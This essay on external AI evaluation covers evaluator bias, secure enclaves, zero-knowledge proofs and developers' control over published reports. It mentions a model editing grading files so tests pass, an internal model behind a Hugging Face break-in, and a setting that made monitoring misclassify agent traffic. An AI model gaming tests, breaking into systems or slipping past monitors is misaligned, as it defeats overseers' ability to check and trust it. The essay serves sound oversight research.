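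Blackwell (1953) showed in general form, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, that the converse is also true. If one experiment is better than another for every decision, the results of the first are enough to imitate the second. An evaluator can't reconstruct an interview with an engineer from a set of transcripts, or the transcripts from the interview, so each is the better source for some decisions. No single ranking of kinds of access will therefore suit every question an evaluator might ask.

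Blackwell's conclusion can fail to hold for two main reasons. He assumed a decision-maker who reasons perfectly, but real evaluators can be swayed by information they should ignore. He also considered only one decision-maker, and when several parties have different interests, information that helps one can hurt another. For example, a developer gains from seeing an evaluator's hidden questions, but this harms the people who rely on the score.

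### Two clues that nobody combines

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of having a certain fault, so the starting odds of the fault are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. One evaluator finds a clue that is three times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it doesn't, which means the clue has a likelihood ratio of 3. Another evaluator finds an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 4. To update on a clue, an evaluator multiplies the odds of the fault by the clue's likelihood ratio.

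| Evidence | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clue | 0.0204 | 2% |
| First clue only | 0.0204 × 3 = 0.061 | About 6% |
| Second clue only | 0.0204 × 4 = 0.082 | About 8% |
| Both clues | 0.0204 × 3 × 4 = 0.245 | About 20% |

If a regulator opens an inquiry whenever the probability of a fault reaches 15 per cent, the two evaluators' clues are enough to trigger one only when combined. A threshold of 15 per cent makes sense if an inquiry would certainly find the fault and costs 15 per cent as much as missing it. Inquiries opened at a probability of 20 per cent would then be worth the cost, even though about four in five would find nothing.

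Combining the evaluators' verdicts doesn't help, because both would vote against an inquiry. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal suspect. Three people know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each leans towards a guilty verdict, so a vote would be unanimous, but if they shared all their evidence, they would find three facts for the suspect and two against.

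The evaluators could sometimes solve this problem without showing each other their evidence. Each could give its likelihood ratio to a regulator, who would multiply the two. But the regulator would need to know roughly where the clues came from. If both evaluators had read the same transcript, and the second had simply understood it better, multiplying the ratios would count the evidence twice, and the right probability would still be about 8 per cent.

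### Facts that groups overlook

People often fail to share what they know, even when they are free to. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

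The students worked in groups of four. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each member got a different two. In some of these groups, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of B's four bad points. Together, the members of each group still had every fact they needed to see that A was best.

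Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A. Only 18 per cent of the 38 groups whose members had each read only some of the facts did so, even though Stasser and Titus had told all the students that others in their group might have different information. Discussion mostly strengthened first impressions. Where the division of facts favoured B, 61 per cent of students preferred him before the discussion and 75 per cent did afterwards. After the discussion, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of his bad points, which the others could have told them.

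All seven divided groups that chose A included at least two members who had favoured him from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if their members began by disagreeing about B and C, but found no sign of this.

These students had little at stake, and they had to rely on memory because they handed back the descriptions before the discussion. Evaluators with documents in front of them might do better. But Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, known as hidden-profile tasks, in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports their finding that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups that shared all the facts. If this figure compares odds, as is common in such analyses, the chance of reaching the best decision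 would fall from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, for example. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites research in which clinical teams were also significantly more likely to make wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were divided in this way.

In AI oversight, everyone has usually read the developer's account, but only one evaluator may have noticed an awkward fact. People in a joint meeting could therefore spend most of their time discussing the developer's account. Evaluators could reduce this risk by writing down their findings before they meet and starting the discussion with whatever only one of them knows.

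Giving the meeting a precise question may also help. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook less when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Whether a monitor missed a particular attack has such an answer, but whether a model is safe enough to release is much more a matter of judgement.

### Experts swayed by context

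The case for withholding information is that people find it hard to ignore what they know. The FBI matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this mistake to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience.

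For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had judged a definite match in casework in 2000. A colleague then showed the expert the same pair, but said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, but didn't know that this was the test. They could take as long as they liked, and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints.

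Only one of the five examiners still found a match. Three now saw a definite non-match, and one thought there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study or the context, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

This result is striking, but the sample was only five people. Dror and colleagues also did not retest any experts without the misleading story, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway after five years. The story also made the expected answer almost explicit, whereas most context is subtler. In a later experiment with a control group, biasing context made fingerprint specialists more cautious. They reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors. That would be only partly reassuring in AI evaluation, because an evaluator who finds everything inconclusive will also miss faults.

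*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who found that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias. Context seems to bias judgement more when the evidence is unclear. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an emotional story made students more likely to see a match between unclear fingerprints, but had minimal effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. A transcript usually shows clearly whether a model changed a file, but it is often much less clear whether the model meant to deceive anyone, so an evaluator's judgement of intent is probably easier to bias.

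Automated scores can bias people too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more similar if they were told the software had given it a high score, although the scores were random. None of the three was the criminal, but 74 per cent of participants picked one. Some would probably have done so without any scores. Human evaluators of AI often start with the transcripts an automated grader has flagged, so they could easily make the same kind of mistake.

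### What a shared briefing costs

Bias does more damage when two evaluators have the same one, because then the second is less likely to catch what the first missed. Suppose each evaluator misses 30 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Now suppose the developer briefs both of them in a shared session before they start, and they come away with the same ideas about where to look. If this gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both miss is:

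0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5 per cent

The first term is the 9 per cent that both would miss by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that the correlation adds. Out of 1,000 faults, the first evaluator catches 700 either way. The second catches another 210 if the errors are independent, but only 105 if they are correlated. The briefing has halved the benefit of a second evaluator, although neither evaluator has become worse individually.

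A good briefing should make each evaluator better, but it would have to cut each evaluator's miss rate from 30 to about 16 per cent to bring the joint miss rate back down to 9 per cent. The table shows the result of a cut to 20 per cent instead.

| Who receives the briefing | Miss rates | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% and 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Both, but it doesn't help | 30% and 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
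| Both, and it helps | 20% and 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Only one, and it helps | 20% and 30% | 0 | 6% |

In this example, the best arrangement is to brief only one of the two evaluators. That evaluator benefits from the developer's knowledge, and the other can still notice what the developer has overlooked or would prefer to leave out.

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI evaluators' errors are correlated, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Even evaluators who receive no briefing are unlikely to make fully independent errors. Two who trained in the same research community may think of the same tests, and if they use the same AI model to read transcripts, they will probably both repeat its mistakes. The Mayfield case shows that confirmation by several experts can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

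### Splitting information to prevent capture

Dividing information can also make it harder for a company to buy silence. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the company it should oversee. Laffont and Martimort (1999) argued in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government can guard against this by splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators.

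Some models of regulation assume that regulators are self-interested and may make a private deal with the company if they gain from it. The government can prevent such a deal by offering a reward for honest reports that is at least as attractive. If each regulator knows less, it can hide less for the company, so a smaller reward is enough to keep it honest.

Suppose a developer has skipped a safety test. Hiding this is worth $10 million to the developer if its model also has a serious fault, because the two facts together would block a release. Otherwise, hiding it is worth $4 million. A regulator that knows about both the skipped test and the fault can demand up to $10 million for its silence. A regulator that knows only about the test can't tell whether the developer would pay that much. To be sure of a deal, it has to ask for no more than $4 million, so a reward slightly above that will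 get it to report the skipped test.

Laffont and Martimort found that their result holds for different company preferences and orders of events, but only if regulators make safe offers, which the company would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. If half of all developers had the serious fault, a regulator might do better by demanding $10 million and risking a refusal, since that would bring in $5 million on average. The regulators also have to act separately, because if they shared everything before approaching the developer, they could bargain as one fully informed regulator.

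*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that dividing regulation between two regulators, rather than giving it to one, reduced the profit that a company earns from knowing more than its regulator. However, it also reduced allocative efficiency, meaning that resources went to less valuable uses.

AI evaluators are probably more likely to be tempted by follow-up work or better access than by a bribe, but the logic is similar. Under OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, each evaluator examines a different part of the company's work. This resembles the separation Laffont and Martimort described, but they were considering how a government might divide up its own regulators, whereas OpenAI had a say in the scope of each assessment and has all of the evidence itself. A developer that wanted to hide a fault could set the scopes so that no evaluator held both clues.

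It would therefore be better for a regulator, or the evaluators jointly, to decide how to divide the work. The findings also don't have to stay separate permanently. If every evaluator reports separately to the same regulator, none of them can take payment to hide what the others have found, and the regulator can still combine their clues.

### Judging first and hearing the context later

Forensic scientists have developed a method, linear sequential unmasking, that limits bias without discarding useful context. The examiner first studies the evidence from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its distinctive features. The examiner sees the reference material, such as the suspect's prints, only after recording these features. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method restricts the changes an examiner may make after this point,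 and that examiners should document any they make.

The order matters because an examiner who starts with the suspect's print may look for its features in a smudged print from the scene, and so find them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official investigation had found this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

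An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that experts receive only information relevant to their task, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist would examine the body before reading anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* suggests that a detective should watch camera recordings before reading what eyewitnesses said. Examiners can also use an evidence line-up, in which they must pick the right reference material from among several decoys.

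One objection is that people who have recorded a judgement may then defend it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the candidate with the most support at the start usually won, even when the group had the facts to change its mind. Related research suggests that almost half of groups would fail on such tasks even if members shared every fact, because they judge new facts in light of their first preference.

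Sequential unmasking partly avoids this problem because examiners record features before reaching a verdict. An evaluator could do the same by writing "the model opened the grading file and changed the expected answer" before deciding whether it was cheating. Reinterpreting an observation like this later is easier than retracting an accusation.

### Where AI evaluators need context first

Nobody appears to have published a trial of sequential unmasking in AI evaluation. Crime scene investigation may be a better comparison than fingerprint analysis, because the investigator has to work out what counts as evidence. *Decision-making at the crime scene* discusses a proposal by Dror and Kukucka that investigators assess the scene before they receive any information about the case. The paper concludes that it is still unclear how to do this in practice.

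AI evaluators have much the same difficulty. A fingerprint contains most of what an examiner needs to describe it, but a transcript can be nearly unintelligible without knowledge of the company's systems. Without that knowledge, METR's researcher at Anthropic would probably have missed at least one of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring.

Some kinds of context bias evaluators more than others. Evaluators need to know what a command does and which files a model may change, and this gives little indication of what to conclude. The developer's view that an incident was harmless is much more likely to influence them, and they can describe what happened without it. Evaluators could therefore ask for technical documents first and the developer's interpretation later.

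In the invented case, a second person on the evaluator's team could review in stages the three tasks that had altered grading files. The probabilities below are only examples.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3 transcripts mixed with 27 ordinary ones, and a guide to the files and permissions | What the model did in each transcript, and a 60 per cent chance that the edits were cheating |
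| 2 | The evaluator's other test results | Any change in the estimate, with the reason |
| 3 | The developer's explanation that the edits were a harmless formatting error | A fall to 20 per cent, with the reason |

Anyone who checks this record can see that the estimate fell mainly because of the developer's explanation, and can ask for evidence to support it. Without the record, readers of the final report might learn only that the evaluator had found nothing serious. The last stage can also raise the estimate, for example if the reviewer meets the engineer who repaired the faulty tasks. An evaluator who avoided all contact with the developer to stay unbiased would never have that conversation.

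This method works better for judging evidence than for finding it. One evaluator could learn the developer's systems thoroughly and look for suspicious behaviour, while a colleague who has not heard the developer's account judges the findings. This is similar to briefing only one evaluator in the earlier example. The method needs at least two people, so Apollo's team of six at OpenAI could probably manage it, but METR's lone researcher at Anthropic could not have.

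Context is easier to withhold from an AI reader than from a person. An evaluator can give the same transcripts to two fresh copies of a model, one with the developer's explanation and one without, and measure how far the explanation changes the verdicts. Dror and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison and used only five pairs of fingerprints, whereas an evaluator could compare verdicts on thousands of transcripts. But if both copies judge a transcript harmless, evaluators shouldn't count this as two independent opinions, because copies of the same model are likely to miss the same faults.

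## Can a model be tested without either side revealing its secrets?

Yes, this is possible, at least for a fixed test of a fairly small model. In 2026 two evaluators tested a Google model without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the weights. The method is much less suitable for investigations, in which evaluators change their questions as they learn more.

Developers don't want to share their models' weights, while evaluators want to keep their test questions secret because training on them could spoil the test. Usually the evaluator gives way and sends the questions to the developer's servers, in return for the developer's promise not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that this promise may not prevent the questions from leaking into training data by accident. They know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator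 an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs code and processes data without letting its operator read either. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. If staff at the cloud company that owns the machine inspected its memory, they would find only scrambled data.

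Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from copying the questions and sending them out. The chip therefore also computes a hash of the software it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

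In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, a test has six steps:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages the exchange. Renting the machine gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks for the signed hash and compares it with the hash of the software it expects. Ideally, it works out the expected hash by building the software from public source code.
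3. If their code has to fit together closely, the developer can supply a fake model and the evaluator fake questions for the other side to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
5. Each side reads the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. Then it shuts down.

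The fifth step could itself reveal secrets, since a developer's code may show how its model is built. Either side can therefore hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only functions on an agreed list. The list could include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, because it has no way to send data out of the enclave, but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions, without learning how the model works.

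Both sides still have to trust someone. A cloud company and a chipmaker that worked together could defeat the protection, and so could a thief who extracted the chip's secret key. Attackers can also try to infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, expect such attacks only from the most capable adversaries, such as states. That is only moderately reassuring, because a state might well want to steal a leading model's weights.

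### From stand-ins to a real model

OpenMined first tried this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. All but 71 seconds of that was time taken by people rather than computers.

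This was a trial run, since neither side had a real secret at stake. The researcher running the test could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models.

That August, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and inexpensive, although the partners call it "frontier class". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them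 before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Google's code for running the model included proprietary components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore accepted that it could neither inspect all of the code nor hold it to the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, although its source code is public. Finally, the partners relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the record of what software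 was running.

These gaps matter more because Google also owned the cloud. An enclave is meant to protect data from the machine's owner, and here the owner was the company AVERI wanted to keep the questions from. Google would probably still have had to make a deliberate effort to obtain the questions, so the pilot did at least guard against accidental leaks. Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores, so their paper is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

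It is also unclear how well the method would work for the largest models. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal details of the model. Speed is less of a concern, because running in an enclave slows computation by less than 5 per cent. Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main delays now come from legal agreements and code review.

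Others are adopting the same tools. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models in enclaves without exposing the records or the models' code.

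### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one in a test, the developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. The evaluator sends a question, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights, and neither side has to trust a chipmaker.

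Checking a proof can be much quicker than repeating the work. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that the product of two matrices, A and B, is C, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating C in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 numbers and check that:

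A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 million multiplications. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of about 2 billion, as in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a wrong C will pass at most about once in 2 billion tries. The verifier has to see A and B in this simple version. Zero-knowledge systems instead run more complex checks on numbers the developer has committed to, and mask them so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

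Producing the proof takes the most computation. The table shows three systems that run on graphics chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the time for zkLLM, and Solberg gives the figures for the other two.

| System | Largest model with a reported time here | Time to produce a proof | Weights stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
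| FlashProve, Anthropic, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Ordinary processors are far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. A 2025 preprint claimed 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint did not describe its experimental set-up.

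Even the fast systems take much longer to prove an answer than to compute it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial system needs to read the same text. But proving the answers in a short test is no longer prohibitively slow or expensive. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving the answers to 1,000 questions would cost $64 and take one chip about 26 hours.

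Sable's proofs have not covered long tasks. The longest covered 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, whereas many of the agent transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in ran to millions of tokens. Each proof also leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and a developer would produce that many by running the 1,000-question test 20 times. FlashProve avoids this leak by hiding the weights.

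A more basic problem is that these proofs don't hide the questions. The developer has to read them to run the model, so it could train later models on them. The commitment only stops the developer from changing the model between seeing the questions and answering them. This protection would be enough for questions the evaluator plans to retire, but not for a test it wants to reuse. Homomorphic encryption would in principle let the developer run the model on questions it can't read, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

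The systems in the table also produce proofs about a copy of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, rather than about the original. In Solberg's tests, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Copies of two other models scored less than 2 points below the originals on standard exams, so a copy's average score may be a fair guide to the original's. Rare faults are harder to judge this way. If a model alters a grading file in 3 of 500 tasks, as in the invented case, its copy might do so in none or in ten.

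### Working in a supervised room

The simpler method is for evaluators to work at the developer's office on its devices, perhaps with an escort, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. This avoids the risks of remote logins and of evaluators losing a laptop with a copy of the model on it. The developer can also check what evaluators take away.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site work was the most secure option but not yet feasible. They thought that governments might see it as intrusive and fear espionage, and that it would require an international body like the nuclear inspectorate. A year later, a METR researcher was working inside Anthropic under a private agreement. Concerns about intrusion and espionage may still apply when a government wants to inspect a foreign developer, but they did not prevent this voluntary visit.

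A supervised room protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. Anything an evaluator types on the developer's devices, including the test questions, may end up in the developer's records. The developer could disconnect the machines and wipe them afterwards, but the evaluator would have trouble confirming that no copy remained.

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Supervised room |
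|---|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluator copy the weights? | No | No | Not easily |
| Can the developer read the questions? | No | Yes | Usually |
| What must the evaluator trust? | The chipmaker, the cloud company and any code it can't read | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The developer |
| Can the evaluator follow a new lead? | Only after both sides approve new code | Only by sending new questions | Yes, within the agreed scope |

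The last row is the best argument for the room. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators can more easily investigate unexpected findings in embedded assessments, and they count this among the main benefits. An evaluator using an enclave cannot overhear useful remarks and has to write new code to test each new idea. The developer can read at least part of that code and reject it.

An enclave therefore seems best for a sensitive test that an evaluator repeats on many models, such as a government's questions about biological weapons. A room is better for finding out why something went wrong. Evaluators could use both, keeping their questions secret in an enclave on the developer's premises and investigating everything else in person.

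### Is it the model that people use?

A genuine result applies to the weights the developer loaded, which may not be the ones its customers get. Song lists ways a company could save money without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or changing the hidden instructions. The most dangerous model might also be one the company uses only internally and never offers for testing.

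*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, so users can check that they are using the model that passed. This would presumably require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves too. Song objects that enclaves work only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Song instead proposes that the developer commit to the model it serves and then prove randomly chosen parts of the work behind each response. At the default settings, the developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would require about 6.6 times as many samples. Song reports that proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from routine use. Brundage and colleagues mention a less demanding possibility, detecting changes in a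 model's weights from its answers alone, but say that researchers need to understand its limits better.

### Bad tests and missing records

None of these methods improves the test itself. An enclave would have scored models on FrontierMath's faulty problems in the same way as on the sound ones. Mutual secrecy could make such errors last longer, because a developer that sees neither the questions nor its model's answers can't object that a question is wrong.

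A perfect enclave would not have exposed the fault in the hypothetical case either. It would have confirmed the model's score, but the evaluator would still have mistaken the three failures for noise.

An enclave could still help search the training transcripts. The developer could load all two million, and the evaluator could load a program that searches them for edits to grading files. The program would find the 400 bad transcripts without the evaluator reading the others or the developer learning what the search was for. But this would work only if the evaluator knew what to look for and the developer loaded every transcript. In the Hugging Face investigation, an enclave could have proved which files METR searched, but not that most of the relevant transcripts were missing at first.

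## Who decides what the public reads?

So far, evaluators have usually written their own public reports, but developers have decided how much evidence stays in them. Developers gave up some of this control during 2026, but they kept the right to remove confidential material and still largely decide what counts as confidential.

A developer can hold four separate powers over an evaluator's report. Advance reading lets it see the text before the public does and prepare a reply. Factual correction lets it point out errors, which the evaluator can fix or dispute. Redaction lets it remove particular passages, and approval lets it block the whole report.

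Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had found and written about the 400 transcripts in which the model edited its own tests. With the first two powers, the developer could argue that the true number was 380 and prepare an answer for journalists. With redaction, it could delete the number, and with approval, it could keep anyone outside from reading about the edits. An evaluator has editorial control if it makes the final decision on the text, apart from any agreed redactions.

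### OpenAI's terms in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved publications by the outside evaluators who tested its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was to protect confidential information and check the facts. It also reproduces parts of the contracts, one of which let evaluators publish their research only if it was non-commercial, disclosed nothing confidential without permission and had OpenAI's written approval.

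That contract made all of an unreleased model's outputs confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovered by using it. Evaluators who tested a model before release therefore started with almost nothing they could publish freely. The restriction depended on whether the model was public on the proposed publication date, so evaluators could wait for the release, but they still needed approval. Another, looser excerpt exempts non-commercial research on versions that anyone can use and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

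Evaluators did publish under these terms. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1 and a report on GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company, before they appeared. OpenAI therefore didn't use its approval to block everything, but the published reports alone can't show what evaluators removed to get approval. OpenAI also summarises outside tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, so some readers learn an evaluator's results only in the developer's words.

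### The October negotiations

In September 2026, the two companies that promised to embed evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI, also promised them freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express.

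Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. These new evaluators may well include Accenture's Faculty.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

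Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but Anthropic's own reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some reports. That is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had promised a month earlier. OpenAI's reply is closer to its promise, but how close depends on what "confidential" means. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's did in 2025, a developer can remove most of a report without rejecting it.

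### What Apollo and Transluce may publish

The agreements of November 2026 give evaluators more control. The table compares them with earlier arrangements. A dash marks a point that public accounts leave unclear.

| Arrangement | Developer reads in advance | Developer corrects facts | Developer redacts | Developer approves | Evaluator may disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published terms, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes | — |
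| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | — | — | Sensitive information | — | No |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Yes | Gave feedback | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | — | Yes |
| Anthropic's position on new evaluators, October 2026 | Yes | May comment | — | Yes | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | — | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | No | Yes |
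| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No, but some results are off limits | Yes, if restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo will publish two reports that together cover the four claims it is assessing. According to terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can therefore publish a conclusion OpenAI dislikes, but perhaps not enough evidence for readers to check it.

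OpenAI probably makes the final decision on redactions, although both agreements say it may "request" them, which suggests that the evaluator could refuse. Disputes over redactions, like those over access, go to OpenAI's own executives and safety committee. Transluce warns that redactions could prevent it from sharing all of its evidence.

The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, although it will examine at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's test for deception catches nine in ten cases in a released model but only three in ten in the internal one, the public report could include only the first figure. Transluce could add that a restriction had affected its conclusions, but readers might not guess how badly the test had failed on the internal model.

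OpenAI has some reason to keep its unreleased models secret, since rivals would like to know what they can do. But the ban covers results that would reveal very little about their capabilities, such as how often a test misses deception. It also applies to the kind of model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR publish a long account of how that model behaved, so it evidently doesn't consider every finding about an internal model too sensitive to publish. The break-in was already public by then, which gave OpenAI a reason to be more open.

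### Trade secrets and softened reports

Companies' fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals is a poor reason to control a report, because evaluators who join a competitor take what they remember with them, even if the report left it out.

A better argument for redaction is that every rival can read a public report. Technology companies also routinely stop the firms they work with from sharing proprietary information, so AI developers are not asking for anything unusual.

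When evidence of risk is also a trade secret, it can lead to arguments and redactions, according to one of Reuters' sources. For example, if a model learned to cheat because of how the developer calculated its rewards, that calculation may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of what went wrong.

The overlap is sometimes smaller. After three weeks at Anthropic, METR described one gap it had found in the company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues explain that changing a single setting made the system misclassify traffic from Anthropic's AI agents, so the system was much less likely to monitor them. This shows readers how the safeguard failed without giving a rival much help in building a better model. It might help an attacker, but that is mainly a reason to fix the gap before publishing.

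Evaluators also depend on developers for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even if a developer makes no threats, evaluators who expect to ask for access again can work out which sentences in a report might make it less likely.

### The Hugging Face report

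METR and Redwood Research's 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in is the best test of these worries so far, because its authors described what happened to their text. Under the agreement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

OpenAI redacted some non-public information. METR says at the start of the report that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

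According to the Reuters report, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

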